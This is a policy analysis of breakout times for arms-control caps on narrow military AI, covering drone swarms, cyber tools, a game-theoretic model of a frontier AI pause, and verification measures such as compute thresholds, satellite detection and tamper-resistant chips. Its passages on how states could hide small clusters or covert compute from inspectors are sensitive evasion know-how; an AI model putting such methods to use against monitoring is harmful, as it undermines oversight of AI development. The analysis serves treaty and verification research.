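Some PLA units have already asked for this kind of access. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice, issued two months after R1's release, in which a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber training range that had to include automated attack functions and work with "DeepSeek and other large models". They say that public documents reveal little about the PLA's offensive cyber abilities, so the notice shows what the unit wanted to practise with but not how well it worked. The House committee devotes a separate annex to Zhipu, which develops the ChatGLM models, and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

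### Project Maven

Image recognition has the longest military record. In April 2017 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven to apply commercial machine learning to video that American drones were collecting faster than analysts could watch it. In December the news site Defense One reported that the software was helping analysts in the Middle East pick out people, vehicles and buildings in footage from a small ScanEagle drone. Maven is an unusually useful case because both dates are firm, and they show that it took less than eight months to go from a decision to first use in the field.

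Preparing the data was a large part of the work. People marked objects in archived drone video, and the first training sets contained more than 150,000 images. In its first days in the field, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. The general in charge, Jack Shanahan, explained that the terrain differed from that in the training footage, with more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. After a little more than a week and several updates, accuracy rose to about 80%.

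A team today would start from a much better base model and might need far fewer labelled images, so the same job would probably take less than eight months. But the team would still have to correct for unfamiliar terrain, which it could do only after seeing that terrain. Maven also had to meet only a low standard, because its software advised analysts, who could ignore it. An 80% success rate would be a serious problem in a weapon that chose its own targets.

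### Guided drones in Ukraine

Engineers in Ukraine have put recognition software into small attack drones. Most small attack drones there began as hobby and commercial designs. A pilot steers by video over a radio link, which tends to fail near the target, where jamming is strongest and the drone is flying low. Ukrainian and foreign firms therefore sell small computers that take over for the final approach. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software keeps it in view and steers towards it without the radio link.

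Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025) that such guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Figures like these come mainly from people who build or fly the drones, and units at war seldom run controlled trials. Weather, the pilot's skill and the strength of the jamming could each change the result considerably.

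Few AI-enhanced drones were in service compared with total drone production. Bondar put Ukraine's purchases of them in 2024 at about 10,000, out of roughly two million drones. In July 2025 the American-German firm Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance computers by the end of that year. It had previously shipped thousands. Ukraine planned to buy around 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so the whole order would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred. Still, a firm with a working product promised 33,000 units in about five months, which suggests that supplying the hardware for large numbers of guided drones need not take long. The announcement does not show whether Auterion kept to the schedule or how many units reached the front in working order.

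The time needed to develop the software is harder to establish, since firms seldom say when they started. One Ukrainian operation has exact dates. On 1 June 2025 the country's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones hidden in lorries, and President Zelensky said planning had started a year, six months and nine days earlier. The drones flew with ArduPilot, a free autopilot written largely by hobbyists, which already existed when planning started. Pilots controlled the drones remotely, and by Ukrainian accounts software could keep them on a planned route if the signal dropped. Getting the drones into Russia and close to the airfields in secret must have taken much of the eighteen months, and better AI would have done little to shorten that work.

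These systems fall short of the swarm that Maren and Toska forbid. A person normally chooses the target, and the software only finishes the approach. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the firm Swarmer to coordinate drones in more than a hundred operations. Each group had well under twenty aircraft, and soldiers still approved the strikes. A state could quickly remove the need for human approval, perhaps in the software settings. Flying much larger groups under jamming would take development and trials that Ukraine had not yet completed, despite its strong incentive to hurry.

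Drones designed from the start as autonomous weapons have also failed in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the American firm Anduril's Altius attack drone in 2024 after several crashed or missed their targets. China has less experience using AI in combat. The Ukrainian summary of the Reuters review describes researchers at the National University of Defence Technology who shrank an image model until it could run on a drone and support target selection without a radio link. It also describes an Academy of Military Science team that ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated naval operations. These projects are probably at an earlier stage than Ukraine's, since simulated ships don't jam radio signals or hide behind smoke.

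### The times compared

| Case | Counted from | Counted to | Time | Step that probably took longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Release of the first Llama, February 2023 | Journal article, June 2024 | 16 months | Unknown; not the computing |
| DeepSeek in PLA tenders | Release of R1, January 2025 | First document naming DeepSeek | About 1 month | None, as the contractor's work had yet to start |
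| TRS intelligence tools | Release of R1 | Company's announcement, March 2025 | Under 2 months | Unknown; most of the product already existed |
| GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud | Start of Microsoft's project, about November 2022 | Service live, May 2024 | 18 months | Building the isolated system |
| Latest models for US forces | Public release | Deployment | 30 days ordered; 3–6 months or more for authorisation alone | Authorisation |
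| Open-weight models on cyber tasks | Closed model reaches a level | Open-weight model matches it | 4–7 months | Waiting for the next release |
| Project Maven | Order, April 2017 | First use in the field, December 2017 | Under 8 months | Labelling images |
| Ukraine's attack on bomber bases | Start of planning | Attack, June 2025 | 18 months | Secret preparation and transport |
| Auterion's guidance computers | Announcement, July 2025 | Promised delivery of 33,000 | About 5 months | Production |

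The intervals range from one to eighteen months, mainly because they measure different things. Only the intervals for Maven and the Ukrainian attack come close to measuring the time between a decision and use in the field. The short Chinese intervals end with a request and a press release, and an estimate for Maren that ended at either kind of event would be much too short.

Announcements also make armies look readier than they are, because companies and ministries tend to announce systems as early as they can. Microsoft's service was live and in the news before the intelligence agencies had accredited it. Haver warns that firms selling generative AI for intelligence work have an incentive to exaggerate what it does, and she did not try to verify their technical claims. Contracts can also mislead. The Jamestown Foundation lists Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company from China's coal belt, among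 the main private firms to win PLA contracts involving DeepSeek. According to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), the PLA barred the company from military procurement for a year in February 2026 for submitting falsified bidding materials, a fairly common offence among its suppliers. If Toska's analysts had dated a Chinese capability from that firm's contracts, they might have counted systems it could not deliver.

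## How long a breakout time is enough, and would it last?

Eight weeks would be a comfortable breakout time if Toska could answer a violation within days, and a useless one if it needed three months. The condition is

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Heinonen divided Iran's breakout time into the time needed to detect a violation and the time needed to act on it. Detection includes working out what the evidence means. Gan notes that a 1989 US government paper on verifying START, the strategic arms treaty then under negotiation, distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Judging can take the longest. American satellites photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, and the US and Soviet governments argued over it until 1989.

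### What a response could be

Scher and colleagues would respond to a forbidden frontier AI project first with diplomacy and sanctions, then allow states to disrupt it by other means. A rival could also quickly resume its own paused work, because a pause leaves its chips and staff in place, but the violator still has its chips too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls this a "compute overhang". If an agreement only lets states detect cheating, both sides keep large amounts of computing power that they can immediately turn to forbidden work, so the agreement's collapse could start an extremely fast race. Fear of such a race might also discourage cheating.

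Toska can't respond with a swarm of its own, since its first is two years away. It could ask an ally for radio jammers, seek sanctions or bomb the workshops. Suppose it would notice Maren's preparations after three weeks and need nine more to get jammers to its troops. Twelve weeks is too long if breakout means building one swarm, which would take Maren eight weeks, but soon enough if it means building fifty, which would take a year. If Toska bought the jammers in advance and could issue them in a week, it would be ready after four weeks, so an eight-week breakout time would be enough. A treaty can therefore meet the condition by helping the weaker side prepare, without lengthening anyone's breakout time. An air strike would also be quick enough, but it would mean a war like the one over Iran.

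### A pause between a leader and a follower

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how the time to respond changes during a pause in frontier AI development. The model can be used to test plans like the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

In the model, two countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The leader is six months ahead. If the follower cheats, it gains on the frozen leader through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods that the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research goes at a steady speed, the catch-up time is

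T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

G is the gap at the start, δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research.

Suppose the follower at first closes a sixth of the gap each month, with four-fifths of that progress coming from diffusion. At a constant speed, it would catch up in six months. But diffusion contributes less as the gap narrows, so towards the end the follower relies mostly on its own research. With δ at 0.133 and δG/a at 4, the formula gives twelve months. Both that figure and the six-month lead come from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan chose the diffusion rate to fit them.

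Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of the follower's own research every year. Doubling a in the simple formula cuts the catch-up time to about eight months, and doubling it again cuts it to about five. Gan's full calculation, which also includes research speeding up as models improve, gives 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 after two. By then the follower's best model is as far behind as it was at the start, but the leader has less than half as long to respond. A monitoring system that exposed every violation within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

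### What it costs to deter cheating

Gan then asks whether both countries would want to keep the agreement. Each values its survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at a further 4. They share control equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

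| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the other responds too late | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, whatever one country does, the other does better by advancing, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, a country that exposes a violation in time restarts its own programme, and both again get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

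If p is the chance of exposing a cheat in time, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p on average. This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when p is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. A chance of roughly one in three is enough to deter cheating because, compared with complying, a cheat gains only 0.7 by succeeding and loses 1.5 by failing.

The other 68% is the chance that a violation succeeds, so deterrence protects the leader only if the follower makes the same calculation. A government that misjudged the odds, or that wanted control more than Gan assumes, might cheat anyway. Spending more on monitoring would improve the leader's odds, but not by much. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring depends on how often it would expose a cheat. Even if each country spent its entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, the chance of exposure at the start of the pause would be only 49%. A 90% chance would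 require each to spend more than three times its gain.

That gain is 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing. The next table shows what each country must pay just to keep the chance of exposure at 32%.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Average findings needed per month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
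| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

As the catch-up time shrinks, monitoring has to work faster to have the same chance of success, and it costs more. The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for inspections. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold until month 31.8. The calculation stops there because a country that cheated later could not catch up before the 36-month pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign. With the original cost, a two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme would end cooperation at month 10.9. Committing both countries to the same safety research would extend it to month 25.5. The pause in *AI 2040* is supposed to last 60 months.

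Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The results are very sensitive to them. If successful cheating were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the agreement would need a 50% chance of exposure to hold, and it would fail on its first day. Gan also runs the game with the catastrophe risks that the rest of the model produces, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible until six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The month in which cooperation ends is therefore not a forecast of how long any treaty would last.

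The catch-up time shrinks because the model assumes that chips keep accumulating, not because of those payoffs. A pause that also froze each side's computing power would remove that cause in the model. Rivals closer in strength would start with a shorter catch-up time. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months without any diffusion.

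The model is probably too optimistic for military use because it omits two things. In the model, monitoring never raises a false alarm, but many innocent activities in a data centre can look suspicious. The model also includes only the resources used for monitoring, although Gan acknowledges that inspections can endanger the inspected country. Iran now cites that fear to justify keeping inspectors out.

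### The case for two to three years

The September 2026 proposal for a pause built around breakout time sets a target without deriving it. The proposal would keep the permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself with no human help or can help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons.

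One argument for such a long breakout time is that AI now speeds up AI research, so the last fifth of the way takes less time than the fifth before it. In Gan's model, research with the same computing power is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Gan overstates the contrast with uranium, where each kilogram takes the same work, because enrichment is also nearly finished long before the product looks dangerous. A state with uranium enriched to 60% has only 3% of the work left. The difference is that engineers can calculate how much enrichment work is left, but nobody can do this for AI.

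That uncertainty is the better argument for a longer target. The author would rather aim for three years and find that the true figure is one than aim for one year and find that it is four months. A threefold margin is not excessive, since estimates of Iran's breakout time under the 2015 deal ranged from seven to eighteen months even though the number of centrifuges Iran was allowed to run was known.

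The one-year minimum is less well supported. The author says that institutions are slow and that many hold their top-level meetings once a year, but admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Governments don't wait for annual meetings in a crisis, and Heinonen expected the IAEA's board to act within a week or two of learning about open enrichment. A year might still be right if sanctions needed that long to work, but the proposal does not estimate response time.

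The author's figures suggest that the target is barely attainable. By these estimates, AI that can fully improve itself is one to two years away at the current pace, and open-weight models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. The author proposes deleting some of the strongest models, at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But deletion can't set anyone back further than the best open-weight model already published. Adding six to eight months to one or two years gives between 18 and 32 months, so a pause might miss even the lower target after its members had deleted every better model. It would also be hard to show that no copy survived, and the engineers would remember how they had trained the originals. Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the time. For example, the author suggests that a pause permitting GPT-6 might have the same breakout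 time as one permitting the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips.

The authority running the pause could also tighten the limits. It could order the deletion of the strongest permitted model if someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, or reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold if someone published a model above the permitted level. This would directly address the erosion of breakout time, unlike the Iran deal, whose limits were due to loosen after ten years. It is politically harder, because owners would have to give up valuable models or chips when someone else had broken the rules.

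How often the limits would have to move depends on research into more efficient algorithms. The author expects a ban on this research to stop most of it, but a limit on computing would not do so by itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that even a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in its catalogue. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. Citing these figures, Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They argue that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

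Readers of *AI 2040* argued about the same problem. One critic thought that researchers would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to make limits on large data centres irrelevant, and wanted legal restrictions on spreading such knowledge. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another participant attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to large-scale computing, without giving evidence. The claim could be true even though half the catalogued innovations needed little hardware, if the few that needed a lot mattered most, but nobody has shown that it is.

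### What carries over to swarms and cyber tools

Gan and the September proposal both assume that the world stops improving its most capable AI, but a domain cap restricts only its own field. While Maren and Toska keep their promise about swarms, companies go on training better general models, and each one they publish raises the level from which a violation would start. A limit on the size of training runs would slow this but not end it, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out. The starting point therefore rises faster under a domain cap than under a pause.

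Growth in computing power, which drives Gan's result, matters much less for swarms. Fine-tuning takes seven of the 56 days in Maren's plan. If the computing power that Maren could use unnoticed doubled every six months, fine-tuning would take about half a day after two years, and breakout time would fall only to about 49 days. In Gan's model, the same growth more than halves the time to respond.

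Cheaper computing does make violations harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that as violations require less computing, more actors can commit them, and finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. They think satellites can reliably spot only sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Maren needs sixteen, so for narrow military AI, finding hidden chips has already failed.

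Deleting models wouldn't work as a remedy either, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. A government that wanted to restore the lost time would have to lengthen some other step. For swarms, that could be a hardware step. Better algorithms don't shorten the time needed to fit an explosive charge or train a crew to handle one, though a larger factory might.

Software that finds flaws in other software has no such slow step, and its breakout time cannot reach two to three years as long as developers keep publishing strong models. Open-weight models are estimated to catch up with the best closed ones in four to seven months, and a treaty's members could use that time only to repair the software they depend on.

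### A new model and no violation

Suppose Maren and Toska have kept their cap on swarms for two years, and a company in a third country publishes a general image-recognition model. Its training run used less than 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so even their much stricter agreement would have allowed it. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at that limit to keep getting more capable as long as algorithms and data improve. The new model can distinguish many kinds of vehicle in bad light and from odd angles, so Maren's engineers now need three days of labelling instead of 21, and one day of fine-tuning instead of seven. These figures are invented, like those in the original plan.

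| Step (days) | Old base model | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling pictures | 21 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 7 | 1 |
| Installing the software on the drones | 14 | 14 |
| Software ready on day | 42 | 18 |
| Arming drones and training the crew, at the same time | 28 | 28 |
| Flight trials | 14 | 14 |
| Breakout time | 56 | 42 |

Maren's breakout time has fallen by a quarter, although the company broke no rule and Maren itself has done nothing. Toska can download the same file. The software work is 24 days shorter, but breakout time falls by only 14 days because the flight trials now have to wait for the drones and crew. An even better model would save no more time unless it shortened the trials. The careful schedule for fifty swarms falls from 364 days to 340.

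Toska may not have lost any warning. With the old model, Maren could leave its drones in their boxes until day 14, because the software would not be ready before day 42. If Toska noticed the arming a week after it began, on day 21, it would have 35 days before the first swarm was ready. With the new model, Maren has to start arming on the first day to finish in 42 days. Toska notices on day 7 and still has 35 days. Maren saved two weeks during which Toska would have seen nothing. Toska would be worse off only if it had been watching the software work, for instance through an informer among the people labelling pictures.

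The hardware gives this protection only while Maren still has to prepare it. The treaty lets Maren's army keep remotely piloted armed drones. If it legally bought thousands and trained crews to fly them, the plan would no longer need the 28 days of arming and training. With the new model, the first swarm would be ready in 32 days, and there would be no arming for Toska to notice.

The cap on the text tool weakens more seriously. In the original plan, the first copy passed its test on day 39, and preparing the data took 28 of those days. If a better language model cut the data work to four days, the copy would pass on day 15. Suppose inspectors visit every thirty days and always recognise the work when they see it, and Toska needs a week to respond. They must then visit at least a week before the copy passes its test. With the old model, inspectors had 32 days in which to expose Maren in time,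 so they always would. With the new model they would have eight, and the chance of a timely visit would be 8 in 30, or 27%. That is below the 32% needed to deter cheating under Gan's assumed payoffs. Inspections every two weeks would raise the chance to 57%, at about twice the cost.

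## What could be limited to lengthen the time, and could inspectors check it?

Visiting twice as often gives Toska a better chance of catching Maren in time, but it does not slow Maren down. To slow Maren, a treaty has to limit something Maren needs, and the limit adds time only if it slows a step on the longest chain of dependent steps. Each row of the table doubles the duration of one step in Maren's plans and shows how many days that adds. The first column of figures uses the original plan, in which the first swarm takes 56 days. The other columns use the better base models, with which Maren needs 42 days for its first swarm, 340 for fifty swarms and 15 for a text tool that passes its test.

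| Step doubled | First swarm, original plan | First swarm, better model | Fifty swarms, better model | Text tool, better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling data | 21 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Installing the software | 14 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| Arming drones | 14 | 28 | 84 | none needed |
| Training crews or analysts | 14 | 28 | 112 | 0 |
| Trials | 14 | 14 | 126 | 10 |

All these durations are invented, but other plausible numbers would show the same pattern. With better base models, limits on data and computing add almost no time to a swarm breakout, because the trials are then delayed by the supply of drones and crews instead of by the software. For the same reason, slowing the arming of drones adds 28 days with the new model and only 14 with the old one.

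### Chips and training compute

The most detailed proposals are for limits on computing, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, first published in November 2025, would limit both training runs and chips. It would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP and, for models that already exist, any further training above 10^23 FLOP. A state planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it, show inspectors the code and data, and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could do a run below 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. To account for different number formats, the draft counts either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

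The rule on chips applies to any group of more than sixteen H100-equivalents that share a site or a fast network. States would have 120 days to register these clusters and move them to declared sites, where inspectors could monitor them. The two rules support each other because, on Scher and colleagues' fairly generous assumptions, sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Training a large model on unmonitored chips would therefore take too long to be useful.

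These limits are the strictest among the four proposals with numerical limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The other three ban training only above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Yet Maren's recognition model needs about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than half the approval threshold and which sixteen H100s could complete in a week. The 13-billion-parameter text model needs about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold.

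A domain cap could set lower thresholds, but they would have to be very low. Halving Maren's chips would add a week to its original plan and nothing to the plan with the better base model. To stretch its first swarm from 56 days to a year by rationing chips alone, a treaty would have to limit Maren to about a third of one H100, roughly the rated speed of a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card. A rule that covered the text model would have to cover jobs that such a card finishes in about a day, which would put students and small software firms under inspection. Scher and colleagues set their limit at sixteen chips partly because few individuals own that many, and they concede that it might have to fall to eight.

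### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how well inspectors could find undeclared data centres of different sizes. The last row applies their reasoning to a site of the size Maren needs.

| H100-equivalents | What shows from outside | If nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site with its own power supply and cooling plant | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts of constant demand; rows of cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
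| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign |
| 16 | Two servers | No distinctive sign |

A data centre is recognisable by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. In a test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that. Electricity records help even less with small sites, because a site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

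These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They base this range partly on ownership records. The research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of sixteen.

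They warn that the figure of 10,000 is based on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But to find Maren's chips in the same way, the agencies would have to detect sites about 600 times smaller. Maren would not need to hide the chips, since the draft agreement would let it keep sixteen in any office.

Maren could also do the work inside a declared data centre, among permitted jobs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly. In the worst case, they could not rule out undeclared work equal to the machines' whole declared capacity. Even with every extra check and assumption in the inspectors' favour, undeclared work equal to about 6% of that capacity remained possible, which is sixteen chips' worth at a site with about 270 chips.

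Inspectors could combine power meters with other methods. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They designed the combination for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. A thousand chips running for two months do more than 500 times the computing that Maren's recognition model needs. Many of the checks rely on random samples and approximations, so a job as small as Maren's would be hard to tell from statistical noise.

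Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules a treaty might set, but only for frontier models specialised for military purposes. They note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. Once good base models exist, limiting computing power does almost nothing to slow the last step towards a narrow military system. It can still slow the arrival of better base models, which are trained at scales that inspectors have some chance of detecting.

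### Chips that enforce rules

If inspectors cannot find small computing jobs, engineers might build chips that block forbidden ones. Onni Aarne and James Petrie examine this idea in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A tamper-resistant case would enclose the AI chip and a small secure processor that monitors what the chip runs. In the milder version, the processor issues reports that other states can trust, and the owner can stop cooperating at any time. In the stricter version, the processor blocks work that breaks an agreed rule, even if someone smuggles the chip abroad.

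Narrow military AI is a hard case for the scheme. Aarne and Petrie note that a state would need to tamper with a large number of chips to escape rules on developing frontier models, whereas a few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning. Their proposal for checking production shows how much the numbers matter. Inspectors would take a random one in a thousand finished devices for close examination. If a state slipped n doctored devices into production, the chance of examining at least one of them would be

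1 − 0.999^n.

For a thousand doctored devices, that is 63%. For sixteen it is 1.6%.

Aarne and Petrie also consider putting such chips inside drones so that states could prove to each other that a person approves every strike, though they call this "quite speculative". Someone would first have to turn the treaty's promise into a rule that a processor can check. That would be difficult for Maren and Toska's treaty, because a processor in one drone cannot easily count the other drones or tell whether a person is really choosing the targets. An army could also replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one when war came. Firms in Ukraine already sell small guidance computers as add-ons for drones, so an army would have many replacements to choose from.

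A lock on civilian drones would be harder still, since a chip can hardly tell that it is controlling a drone, let alone "whether it is dropping packages or bombs". Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that states could limit the drones themselves by promising not to build them in huge numbers, which others could check fairly easily without special chips. They ask in a footnote how anyone could then ensure that a large fleet of civilian drones could not be rapidly turned to military use, but they don't answer. This is the central question for Maren, whose factories can build enough airframes for fifty swarms in half a day. Elsewhere they suggest fitting civilian drones with the secure chips, but that has the same two problems of purpose and replacement.

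According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start on the simplest methods at once, by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews would need little preparation. Scher and colleagues consider current an estimate that chips secure enough to rely on against a state that fears exposure are two to five years away, and that less secure versions are possible in months. Refitting existing chips might take another one or two years.

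Progress since then has been slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which first appeared in November 2024, estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant monitoring firmware these methods rely on does not yet exist. Aarne and Petrie give no date for secure chips in drones.

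### Base models

A treaty could also restrict who trains or publishes new base models. A rule that kept the better models unpublished would have prevented Maren's plan for a first swarm from shortening by 14 days and its plan for the text tool from shortening by 24 days. Such a rule would add the most time for software that finds flaws in other software, where a state can now wait a few months for an open-weight model to catch up. If developers stopped publishing strong weights, a state without a good model of its own would have to train one, steal one or get round the developers' restrictions, any of which could take longer than waiting does today.

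Limiting the release of model weights would burden many civilians. Universities and companies run open-weight models on their own machines because they cannot send confidential data to an outside supplier, and Maren's drone makers probably build on them too. Inspectors could easily spot published weights, since anyone can see them, but would have little chance of spotting a private handover on a memory stick. A single developer in a country outside the treaty could also undo the limit for everyone by publishing a model.

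Even Scher and colleagues' strict draft would leave Maren's engineers most of what they want. It targets general models that could lead to superintelligence and encourages research on narrow applications. Its technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles from the training limits, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues also note that the draft's definition of AI should not cover "obviously-safe" systems such as image recognition. But a model that lets a moving car tell a lorry from a bus at night already does much of what a drone needs to find a target. A domain cap on swarms would therefore have to restrict models that Scher and colleagues want to leave alone.

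Developers of closed models can limit access without asking anyone to delete anything. Aarne and Petrie think that secure chips might one day guarantee that a model's weights never leave approved hardware, so customers could use the model but not copy it. That would suit a cap on cyber tools, where obtaining the model is the main delay. But it would have to work almost perfectly, because one compromised device might be enough to extract the weights.

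### Military data

Labelled military data has fewer civilian uses than any other software ingredient. If a ban prevented Maren from keeping archives of labelled tank images or intercepted messages, it would have to spend the 21 days on labelling in its original swarm plan, or the 28 days on data work in its text-tool plan. The ban would inconvenience few people outside the armed forces, though researchers who count destroyed vehicles in published photographs hold the same kind of images.

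Armies need such archives for intelligence work that the treaty permits, and an inspector would have to search classified files to find them. Scher and colleagues' draft shows roughly how much access a state might grant. Inspectors would see the training data only for runs above 10^22 FLOP, which would exclude a run the size of Maren's. They would be supervised, their access would be logged, and they could not take copies away.

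Even with full access to a large training run, inspectors could miss the records that adapt the text model. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe could confirm that 90% of a frontier model's training data obeys a rule, but not necessarily all of it, and these records would make up only 0.005% of a trillion-token training set. The limit is also becoming less useful, since the better recognition model needs only three days of new labels.

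### Test ranges and exercises

Better base models do not shorten the trials. If the cap covers only swarms in service, Maren can hold the trials in peacetime with dummy charges and skip them when it breaks out. Fifty swarms would then take 214 days instead of 340. A less careful army that fits out its drones during the trials would need 256 days with the trials, so skipping them would save only 42. A ban on trials would preserve between 42 and 126 days for fifty swarms. The ABM Treaty similarly kept air-defence missiles from becoming a ready-made defence against ballistic missiles by banning tests of them in that role.

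A satellite cannot pick out thirty small drones in flight, but a realistic trial also needs open ground, target vehicles and radio jammers, and neighbouring states can often detect jamming. Maren could run its early tests unnoticed in a hangar or in simulation, so a cap on swarm trials could apply only to outdoor flights. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests similarly left out underground explosions, which were hard to detect.

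Other arms control methods might carry over. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other almost all the data their missiles transmitted in test flights, together with any equipment needed to play it back. States could exchange flight logs from permitted drone exercises in the same way, but logs are easy to edit, so inspectors would have to record at least some of the flights themselves. START I also kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites, where rocket launches are legal. A cap on swarms could similarly keep army drone units away from the fields where companies rehearse light shows.

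A ban's effect on civilian businesses depends on its wording. A ban on flying more than twenty drones together would be easy to check, but it would end drone light shows and hamper crop spraying. If the ban covered only drones that select targets, those businesses could continue, but inspectors would have to examine the software to know whether a flight broke the rule.

### Airframes, sensors and production lines

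Inspectors could count airframes fairly easily, but a useful limit would ruin the country's drone industry. Output would have to fall from a million drones a year to about 6,500 before supplying 1,500 airframes took as long as the 84 days Maren needs to fit out fifty swarms. Limiting sensors would be no more practical. No step in Maren's plan is held up by the supply of daylight or thermal cameras, and both have common civilian uses. A daylight drone camera is much the same as one in a phone, and firefighters and building surveyors use thermal cameras.

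Toska's position is different because it imports its drones. An embargo on aircraft and explosive charges accounts for 90 of the 104 weeks it would need for a first swarm. Export controls can therefore keep Toska far from a swarm without slowing Maren, and Toska might reasonably ask why it should sign a treaty that relies on them.

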